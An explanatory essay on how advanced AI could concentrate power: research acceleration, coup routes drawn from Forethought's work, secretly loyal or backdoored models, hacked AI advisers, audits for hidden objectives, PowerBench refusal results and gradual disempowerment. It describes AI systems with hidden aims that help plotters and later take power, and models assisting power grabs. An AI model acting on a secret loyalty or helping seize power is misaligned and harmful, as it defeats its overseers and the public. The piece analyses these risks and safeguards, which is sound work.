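Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, though there is little evidence that it can ask deep new questions. Patel thinks that ability matters less in AI research, because developers mainly want to know whether a new training method works and can make progress by trying many combinations of known ideas. One weakness of the comparison is that checking a finished proof by computer takes little computing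 power, while a convincing test of a training method may need thousands of chips.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the estimates for chess and computer vision, expects a slower transition. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a software-only explosion a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, put it above 50 per cent. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence that a fixed stock of chips and data could support the many doublings an explosion would require.

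Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will already be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest shop for computer games, and robots will fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil and Kokotajlo also agree that a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an explosion within three years is high enough that society needs a plan for it.

### What lets rivals catch up

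A developer's rivals don't stand still while it automates its research, and several things help them close a gap.

Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2024 its models rivalled OpenAI's. Publication spreads ideas even faster. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. The leading developers now publish much less about their methods. If AI did most of the research, they would also depend less on people who might leave.

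Competitors can learn from a released model by training their own on its answers. In 2023 a Stanford team trained the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model and cost less than $600 to make. However, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that such copies picked up a model's style much better than its knowledge. Copying a model's reasoning has worked better. In January 2025 DeepSeek made several small models much better at mathematics by training them on worked solutions from its own larger model, R1. A developer can make such copying harder by hiding its model's reasoning, or impossible by keeping the model for internal research.

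Theft could close a gap almost at once. Stalin's spies got him an atomic bomb design, but he still had to build an enormous industry to use it. A thief who obtained a model's weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, says developers should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their weights and secrets (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He fears that China could otherwise steal the leading system during an intelligence explosion.

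A stolen model also goes out of date. If the leader's capability grows tenfold a year, a month-old copy is behind by a factor of 1.2, or 1.5 if the growth is a hundredfold. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, argued that leaks and spying happen at a human pace and so would matter less as AI-driven progress sped up. But a thief could also use the stolen model for research, and the race would then depend largely on who had more chips.

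Rivals' own automation may be the strongest of these forces. OpenAI and Anthropic are automating their research at the same time, so both benefit from the feedback loop. If returns to research fall below 1, the leader slows down first and the follower gains on it. Even if returns stay above 1 for years, software efficiency has a limit, and the gap would shrink as the leader approached it.

Money can widen or narrow the gap between AI developers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a second feedback loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. This loop can help a follower with a better business catch up, but makes it harder for a company with few customers to stay at the frontier.

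A leader might also choose to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei urged developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. A company that did this alone would give up part of its lead, so it would have a strong reason to want its rivals to slow down too.

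To get far ahead and stay there, a developer would probably need to keep its best systems secret, prevent theft and have at least as much computing power as its rivals. A lead of several months seems much more likely than a permanent monopoly. But a temporary lead could have permanent effects if the developer used it to seize control of a state.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for complete world domination. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that the country leading in AI might gain such an advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms, because its economy would grow to be much larger than all the others combined.

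The argument depends on growth that keeps speeding up. If machines could do nearly all work, a country could use its output to build more machines and do more research, which would raise output again. Each doubling of the economy might then take less time than the one before. Suppose two countries' economies follow the same growth path, one a year behind the other. When output doubles every 20 years, the leader's economy is only 3.5 per cent larger. When it doubles every year, the leader's economy is twice as large, and when it doubles every three months, it is 16 times as large.

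In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) considers scenarios in which one country controls more than 99 per cent of world output. To reach that share, a country that began with a quarter of world output would have to double its economy about eight more times than everyone else. Even if output doubled every three months, that would require a lead of about two years. Great powers have held leads that long, but today's leading AI developers are months apart.

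Factories also need energy, minerals and land, which a country can't multiply as easily as software. It could buy these from abroad, but the sellers would then share in the growth. Davidson also considers whether the leader could get around such limits by being first to exploit resources in space. But technology could spread abroad and let other countries grow just as fast, although the leader's companies might own many of the new factories there and keep the profits.

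Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. This is a large assumption, because a country that could see itself becoming powerless would have good reason to act early. Sanctions could also work for a while, because American developers depend on chips from Taiwan and on the Dutch machines used to make them. Until the United States had replaced those suppliers, it could not easily outgrow the world against their wishes.

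The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the industrial revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and says that the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance. But an early lead may not last. Britain industrialised first, but the United States had a larger economy by the end of the nineteenth century.

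### Inventing a technology and using it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that cases like Britain's follow a pattern in which a country gains most from a general purpose technology by spreading it through its whole economy, whether or not it invented the technology. The more common view is that countries rise by dominating an important new industry early and collecting the profits.

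Ding tests the two explanations on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, the most impressive science-based industry of the time. But the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to its use of machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. The United States also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because the United States used computers much more widely.

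If Ding is right, a country with the second-best AI models could gain more than the country with the best ones, provided its firms and hospitals used AI more. Europe and the United States can buy most of the same models, yet economists expect AI to raise American growth more. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) cites research by Bick and colleagues that points to America's much higher past investment in information technology as a reason.

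If AI makes economies grow very fast, countries that adopt it slowly could lose a great deal of income, even if no one withholds the technology from them. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) modelled what happens if developing countries adopt AI some years after the richest ones. In its central scenario, the delay leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

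Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and AI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that weaken Ding's argument. A country with no engineers couldn't do much with a machine tool, but sufficiently capable AI could supply some of the missing skill itself. The inventing country may also have more control over who uses AI, because its government can cut foreigners off from a model that runs on domestic servers, as the United States briefly did with Claude Fable 5.

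The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to remain slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to use them. Methods can improve quickly, but organisations need time to change how they work, just as factory owners took decades to reorganise their workshops around electric motors. Mistakes also make people cautious. One widely used system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in a hospital.

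Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Those figures are old, and today's agents can do far more than the chatbots of 2024.

AI companies are an exception to slow adoption. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent between February and August 2026, according to The Rundown AI, although the measurement relied partly on Claude's own ratings. These companies already have the technical staff and don't have to persuade a hospital board or wait for a customer to rebuild a factory. Slow adoption would therefore do much more to stop a country from outgrowing the rest of the world than to stop a developer from pulling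 ahead in research. It could also make a developer's lead more dangerous, because other organisations would take longer to use AI to defend themselves.

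## How could a small group use AI to take power?

A developer or government that had much better AI than anyone else, even briefly, could use it to seize control of a state. Earlier plotters, such as Wolfgang Kapp in Berlin, needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group takes power illegitimately by relying on AI instead. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They think even an established democracy could fall this way.

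### The AI that a coup would need

"AI-Enabled Coups", a report published in April 2025, considers AI that beats the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion. The AI would also have to control robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. AI has become much better at hacking since then, but no robot can yet do everything a soldier does.

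The number of AI workers matters as well as their skill. Forethought estimates that, if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain, a developer could run between 1 and 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy could work about five times as many hours a year as a person, so together they could work as many hours as 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate is very rough, and elsewhere Forethought's report says there might be only millions of copies. But even a few million AI experts would greatly help plotters who couldn't trust human experts.

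Even AI that doesn't reliably do what its controllers want could enable a coup. An AI system with hidden aims might help someone take power and later seize that power for itself. In a shorter post, also called *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare coups with the danger of AI taking over on its own behalf. They consider the two dangers comparable in importance and think coups have received much less attention. Superhuman AI seizes power in both cases, but in a coup it does so for the people who control it.

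### Workforces loyal to one leader

Even dictators need people to fight and work for them, and people can refuse. AI workers could remove this limit if their developers trained them to obey a single leader. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen automatically, because AI that runs weapons or government offices would attract a lot of scrutiny. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI, even before they think of seizing power. A president can argue that soldiers already obey the commander-in-chief, so robots should too. Managers at an AI company can argue that extra ethical limits would make the AI systems they use as engineers less productive.

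Developers would also struggle to specify what a system should do when the law, its orders and ordinary morality conflict. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is threatening war. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order, even though nobody planned a coup when the army acquired them.

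Some governments already hope to replace many of their officials with AI. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that Russia's digital development minister thinks AI could replace half the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, says that some of its presenters are AI-generated, and is pleased that they need no salary and can't get arrested. They also can't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she interrupted a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

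AI can also help a ruler watch the people who remain. Nagawa (2026) warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that autocrats could use it to root out officials who delay orders, leak documents or refuse to cooperate. According to Gunitsky, an early Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. But local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it was watching, who could resist because the state still needed them.

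### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. A human spy can work in only one office at a time, but a developer could deploy thousands of copies of a compromised system across a government. Researchers have already trained language models that behave normally until they receive a particular signal. Current versions of this hidden behavior are fairly crude, and an executive couldn't easily build a secret loyalty into a major commercial model without colleagues noticing.

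Forethought expects it to become easier to give AI systems secret loyalties if AI takes over most AI research. Fewer people would then see how a new model was made, and the executives who direct the research would have more opportunity to interfere. Government officials, other employees or foreign spies might also try. Each generation of AI would help build the next, so a loyalty could pass between generations before it reached a military system. An army that tested only the finished system might miss it.

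Hidden loyalty is the most speculative part of the argument. It requires AI that can hide its purpose from experts looking for it, and detection methods will improve too. Forethought concedes that hiding a loyalty may not be inherently easier than finding one. It worries mainly that auditors would have weaker AI than the developer and too little access to the model and its training data.

### Exclusive access

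Plotters with much better AI than everyone else might not need AI loyal to them inside the government or army. Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to shrink as costs rise and as AI speeds up its own improvement. A government might also merge the developers into a single national project.

Access could narrow within a company as well. Many employees now use the newest models, sometimes with few safeguards, before the public gets a restricted version. As models become more dangerous, a company might sensibly limit its staff's use of them while the chief executive or senior officials keep full access. If AI also replaced the researchers, few people would have a reason to use the strongest models. As of April 2025, according to Forethought, no rule required developers to tell the public what their internal models could do.

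Each of these dangers makes the others worse. A chief executive whose AI staff obeyed every order could have them build secret loyalties into later systems. A secretly loyal system could do its best work only for its hidden master, who would then have exclusive access to its full abilities. A head of state with much better advisers than anyone else could work out how to get obedient systems into the army, and whether enough of them would support a coup.

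In a fictional scenario from Forethought, Nathan Reeves runs a national AI project in 2030. He replaces the researchers with AI that answers to him alone, then makes later systems secretly loyal to himself because he fears what the Pentagon will do with them. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has the army's robots surround the White House. Many people might share his original motive, which suggests that a developer couldn't rule out a coup just by hiring people without obvious ambition.

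### Six routes to a coup

Forethought describes four routes that use military AI and two that update older methods. The table includes some of the safeguards Forethought proposes.

| Route | What the plotters need | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Autonomous weapons that obey one leader | Several officials must approve large operations, and a court may veto them |
| Secret loyalty | Autonomous weapons that secretly serve someone outside the chain of command | Several independent suppliers, and audits of their AI |
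| Hacking | Widely used autonomous weapons, and much better hacking than the defenders have | Use the best hacking AI to secure military systems first |
| Secret arms build-up | AI and factories that can produce weapons with few workers | Government oversight of weapons research and of factories that could switch to weapons |
| Conventional military coup | Control over the information and advice that officers receive | Share strategic AI widely, so that officers don't rely on one adviser |
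| Takeover by an elected leader | Much better political and legal advice than opponents have, and loyal AI in government offices | Ban partisan use of government AI, and give the legislature access to the best systems |

Plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Officers often stay out of a coup they believe has already won. In one scenario, plotters create that belief by hacking an AI adviser that most officers use, so that it tells them all at once that the rest of the army supports the new government.

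In the sixth route, a leader could use powers the government already has. Many laws go largely unenforced because officials lack the time. With cheap AI labour, the leader could have every opponent's tax returns checked in detail and leave allies alone. Each investigation might be lawful, which would make the abuse hard to challenge in court.

A coup in one country would usually fall short of extreme power concentration, in which a group disempowers most of humanity. But Davidson and colleagues think a person who wanted to rule the world might do best by first seizing control of the country with the leading AI.

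### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post in Forethought's newsletter, gives a probability of about 23 per cent for the wider danger that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend.

Most of that risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 per cent. They are less likely mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

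The 23 per cent figure includes outcomes that may not involve a coup. In the first of the two largest routes, the autocrat already rules a country and could dominate the others without overthrowing anyone at home. The figure also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that its controllers make it reliable. Someone who gave the first assumption an 80 per cent chance, and the second a 60 per cent chance if the first held, would put the chance of all three things happening at 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 11 per cent.

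The numbers come almost entirely from one person's judgement. nonplus combined overall guesses with a simple model, but the model's inputs were more detailed guesses, and the stated ranges are wide. Dividing a problem into steps can make a forecaster think more carefully without making the answer accurate. Suppose a route needs four things to happen in turn. The route has a 6 per cent chance if each step has a 50 per cent chance, but a 24 per cent chance if each step has a 70 per cent chance. Few people could say which of those guesses about the politics of superintelligence was better.

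The ranking of the routes seems more useful than the total because it suggests that safeguards aimed only at company executives would miss most of the danger.

### Would anyone stop them?

There is good reason to doubt that a company could stage a coup, because the government could notice the preparations. Factories need land, electricity and materials, and officials can inspect them. Forethought replies that AI could design and build weapons much faster than governments expect, with few workers who might report it. A company could also build an ordinary robotics business first and convert its factories to make weapons only when the government tried to break it up. Even so, officials would see the business growing for some time before the company had an army.

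This protection is much weaker against a head of government, because the intelligence services and police report to that person. Foreign governments would probably notice too, but they could do little to reverse a coup in a country with nuclear weapons.

Another objection is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly and are careful about weapons that act on their own. Forethought agrees they will be cautious but expects competition between great powers to push them to move faster, particularly if AI makes weapons improve very quickly. In a war, going without an untested system could seem more dangerous than using it. Slow adoption would still give legislatures and courts more time to set rules. It would weaken the first three routes in the table most, and would do less to stop an elected leader who needed only analysts and lawyers.

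Several competing developers could also check one another, since the leading ones are only months apart. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) still considers the future precarious, because armies and police may come to need AI to defend themselves against other people's AI. If AI research accelerated, a defender using a system a few months old might lose. The three leading developers are subject to the same government, so they don't provide three independent checks on its leader.

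The people who maintain the AI might refuse to cooperate, just as soldiers have. Gunitsky, who developed this argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, compares them with Rome's Praetorian Guard, which protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. A ruler who automates the police depends on a few engineers whose work is too technical for the ruler to judge. They could withhold a warning about a rebellion or let a surveillance system fail at a crucial moment. Russia's government seems to understand this dependence. When technical workers began leaving in 2022, it exempted them from conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

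Most autocracies would also have to rent frontier AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre central to the Emirates' plans, so American law could affect whether the Emirati state keeps working. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression.

Gunitsky's argument works well for AI that still needs human engineers. Forethought assumes AI that can do the engineers' work better than they can, so a ruler with such AI might no longer need them. Until then, dependence on engineers would make a ruler less secure without necessarily protecting the public, because engineers who could disable a police state could also take it over or sell their help to a rival.

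Courts, elections and a free press have stopped many would-be autocrats, but Hadshar says in an interview with Qureshi that these checks evolved for people who act at human speed and with human abilities. A court that takes a year to decide a case would have trouble restraining a leader whose AI could prepare a hundred new measures in a week. Hadshar suggests giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a court or legislature could keep up.

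### What developers tell their models

If AI replaces the human supporters who might have refused to help with a coup, a model that refuses could partly make up for their loss. Anthropic adopts this idea in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which it uses in training to explain how the model should behave. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a seizure of power has traditionally needed, and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the person gaining power uses fair methods, can still be held to account by courts or elections, and acts openly. Helping a group seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it.

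OpenAI's rules are less direct than Anthropic's. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rule out using them for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. These rules would cover many of the steps towards a coup, but they give less guidance on how to recognise an illegitimate seizure of power, or on what a model should do if OpenAI's own leaders attempted one.

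Neither document can bind a model that the developer trains differently. Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup, whereas Anthropic uses the constitution to tell Claude to avoid unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Anthropic has a good reason for caution, since a model could misread an innocent conversation or fall for faked evidence. But this means Claude might refuse to join a plot and still not warn anyone about it.

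### PowerBench

Researchers have begun to test whether models refuse such requests. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) contains 576 requests in which a user wants help to change who has power, and 192 that shift no power but that models often refuse. The requests concern work, government, markets, personal relationships and other settings. None specifies a method, so a refusal can't be an objection to the method. The researchers sent each request to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. Another model judged the answers and counted partial help as help.

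| Type of request | What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | To gain power by taking it from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | Help with something else that models often refuse | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabbing most often and self-empowerment least often among the three types of power-shifting request. They refused to help take power from an individual 13.8 per cent of the time, and from a whole society 41.3 per cent of the time. Models therefore seem to refuse more often when more people would lose power, but most still helped with most of the requests against a society.

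Differences between models were much larger than most differences between users. On average, the most willing model refused 1 per cent of the power-shifting requests, and the least willing refused about 35 per cent. Someone refused by one model could therefore try another. Martorell and colleagues found no clear sign that models were warier of already dominant users for any single type of request, but they did find a modest effect when they combined the types.

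Models were more cautious when the user claimed to be an AI agent. For power-grabbing requests, the odds of refusal roughly doubled, which would raise a refusal rate of 20 per cent to about 35 per cent. This caution matters in an automated organisation, where many orders would come from other AI systems, but it would offer little protection if those systems could pass themselves off as people.

Nationality had a small effect. American and Chinese models were somewhat more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. When the researchers switched the user's side from American to Chinese, or the reverse, the average refusal rate changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points.

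PowerBench is a better measure of everyday bias than of coup risk. It tested models with their reasoning turned off and sent them only one message at a time. Someone plotting a coup could spread the work over hundreds of harmless-looking requests, or use a version of the model without safeguards. Access to such a version is mainly limited to the developer's own staff, and possibly a government with a special contract.

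### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, a dispute over such a contract tested whether a developer could limit what a government did with its AI. The US Department of Defense had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic barred the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but the department wanted permission for every lawful use.

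Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to control such weapons. It also said that AI could combine scattered records, many of them legal to buy, into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, and that the law had not been updated to address this. The department replied that it had no plans for either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Its main objection was that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate.

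On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label would also keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. It accepted lawful use as the general standard, but said the contract protected similar limits and let it keep its own technical safeguards.

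Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

Forethought had recommended contract terms as a safeguard partly because a government can't change them on its own. In this dispute the government couldn't rewrite the terms, but it could punish the supplier and switch to another. A developer's limits are therefore much stronger if its competitors insist on the same ones. The department's objection also has some merit, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A legislature could address both sides' concerns by writing the limits into law.

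### Audits

An audit for secret loyalties has to find behaviour that a model has learned to hide. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The result is encouraging, but the hidden aim was fairly simple, and no superhuman AI was helping to conceal it.

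Auditors therefore need access, and Forethought wants them to see the training code and its history of changes as well. It also wants companies to split a model's development among separate teams and to store a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that others could detect later tampering. Security rules would have to apply to the most senior executives, who have the most to gain from an exception.

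Present commitments fall well short of this. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. A board may catch a dishonest employee, but it is a poor check on a chief executive who chose most of its members, or on a president who is working with the company.

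### AI that follows the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should train AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers must. Such training would block the crudest coups, because ordering troops to arrest a parliament is plainly illegal almost everywhere. It would also be easier to defend publicly than training AI to follow a company's own moral views.

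The rule would work less well when the law is in dispute. In March 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without it. The authorities had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers intimidated many of the others. An AI official would have had to decide whether that vote was valid, perhaps while the government's lawyers argued that it was. Forethought also points out that some preparations for a coup, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI, may not be illegal, so developers would have to forbid them separately.

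Some simpler rules would leave less to the AI's judgement. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any rebellion. It also wants each weapon to have an off-switch that works independently of the AI. But whoever controlled the off-switches could disable loyal forces too, so no single person should control all of them.

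### Several suppliers

Buying military AI from several companies would prevent anyone from controlling every weapon through a single hidden loyalty, but only if the suppliers were independent at every stage. If four companies each built a quarter of an army's robots but three of them used the same developer's AI to design the software, one compromised developer could control three quarters of the robots.

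Using several suppliers would also increase the chance that at least one was compromised. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone secretly controls the whole force. With four equal suppliers, the chance that at least a quarter of the force is compromised rises to about 19 per cent, while the chance that half or more is compromised falls to about 1.4 per cent. Using several suppliers is therefore a good safeguard if a quarter of the force couldn't win, but it could be harmful if a quarter would be enough. In past coups, a small force has often won because other forces stood aside. An army would need to train its systems and officers to resist a compromised part of the force at once, and make sure they could communicate without the compromised supplier's equipment.

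A government can spread its purchases across several developers only if enough capable ones remain willing to sell to it. In early 2026, only a few American companies could supply the most advanced models, and the Department of War tried to exclude one of them.

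## Could power concentrate without anyone seizing it?

People could also lose most of their power without a coup or any other plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people lose influence over institutions that no longer depend on them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

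The owners of AI companies might gain the power that workers lose, which could lead to extreme power concentration. But owners could lose control too, leaving no small group in charge. A firm whose directors insist on making every decision may lose business to one that lets faster AI decide.

### What institutions need from people

People influence the economy as workers, who can leave or strike, and as customers, whose spending shapes what firms make. Most people's spending depends on their wages. If the labour share of income fell far enough, firms would make less for ordinary households and more for wealthy owners, governments and other firms. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than its rivals, so even a well-meaning employer might not do so for long.

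Governments need people to pay taxes and carry out decisions, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The need for mass armies may also have helped extend the vote to more people. AI could generate that revenue and carry out those decisions instead. It could also let a government write rules so complicated that citizens would need AI to challenge a decision.

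Culture is the least obvious of the three systems that Kulveit and colleagues discuss. Stories, beliefs and customs have always needed human minds to spread, so a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out. This protection is weak, since people have kept many harmful customs for centuries. It would be weaker still if AI wrote most of what people read and many people had AI companions. Ideas could then spread because they held people's attention, or because other AI systems passed them on, whether or not they benefited anyone. This part of the argument also has the least evidence, because nobody has a good measure of how well a culture serves people.

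A change in one system can speed up change in the others. Suppose AI companies come to pay a third of a country's taxes. The government then has a reason to relax the rules on them. If it does, they replace workers faster and their share of taxes grows. The companies can also spend some of their profits on lobbying and on persuading the public that the change is normal. A government that wanted to slow down might worry about falling behind other countries.

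People have often used one system to correct another, for example by voting for a government that taxes a market's winners and supports its losers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would only shift the burden to the state. People who once earned wages from thousands of employers would all depend on payments from one government, just as it was losing its practical reasons to listen to them.

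### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think governments and companies invest in people largely because it pays. Suppose a government spends 10,000 dollars on training a worker, and the training raises the worker's lifetime earnings by 50,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back 15,000. If AI can do most of the same work and the training adds only 10,000 to earnings, the government gets back 3,000 and loses 7,000. It would then have no financial reason to pay for the training, though it might still do so because it cares about its citizens or wants their votes.

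The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A rentier state is one that lives mainly on income from such resources rather than on taxes on its people's work. Drago and Laine expect governments to become rentier states that live on taxes from AI companies, their suppliers and the businesses that use their products.

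Rich democracies are still far from this. Company taxes brought in only 11.5 per cent of the average OECD member's revenue in 2022. But that could change quickly if wages shrank. If a government taxed wages and capital income at the same rate, capital would supply 40 per cent of the revenue from the two taxes when labour's share of income was 60 per cent, and 80 per cent when labour's share was 20 per cent.

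Drago and Laine argue that companies could do without ordinary customers as well as workers, because companies, governments and rich owners could sell one another land, energy and computing power while most people's spending dwindled. Oil states already sell most of their oil to foreigners rather than to their own citizens. They also think the curse would be stronger with AI than with oil, because oil can run out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

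### What oil has done to democracy

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he adjusted for income and other differences, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some evidence for three explanations. Oil money let governments keep taxes low and buy support, and it paid for larger security forces. It could also make a country richer without creating the educated, specialised workforce that elsewhere demanded a say in government.

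Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

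*The Big Oil Change* (2014), by Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross, reanalysed the data and found little sign that oil harmed democracy before the 1970s but clear signs that it did afterwards. They think this is because foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments in many developing countries took over their oil industries. Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) combined the results of 29 studies and found that oil went with less democracy on average, although the relationship varied by region.

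Oil might protect democracy in some places. Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that the rich in very unequal countries have less to fear from voters when oil, rather than taxes on their wealth, pays for public services. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades after 1958 while oil paid for much of its government.

On balance, oil money probably helps autocrats stay in power when it goes straight to the government. AI differs because most of its profits now go to a few companies, which are easiest to tax for the governments of the countries where they are based. Many other governments would lose taxes on wages without gaining much from AI. They would still need money from their citizens, who would have less of it.

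### Norway and Oman

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over 1.7 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 dollars per person, and its democracy is very healthy. Drago and Laine credit its institutions, because Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

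Hadshar suggests another explanation in the interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Norway may have stayed democratic because it never depended on oil as heavily as some other oil producers. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with about 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea.

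One country's example isn't enough to show which explanation is right. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* similarly objects that the two countries it contrasts, Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, differ in far too many ways to show what institutions achieved. Norway's economy also still depends on its people's work. No democratic government has yet been able to do without both its citizens' taxes and their labour.

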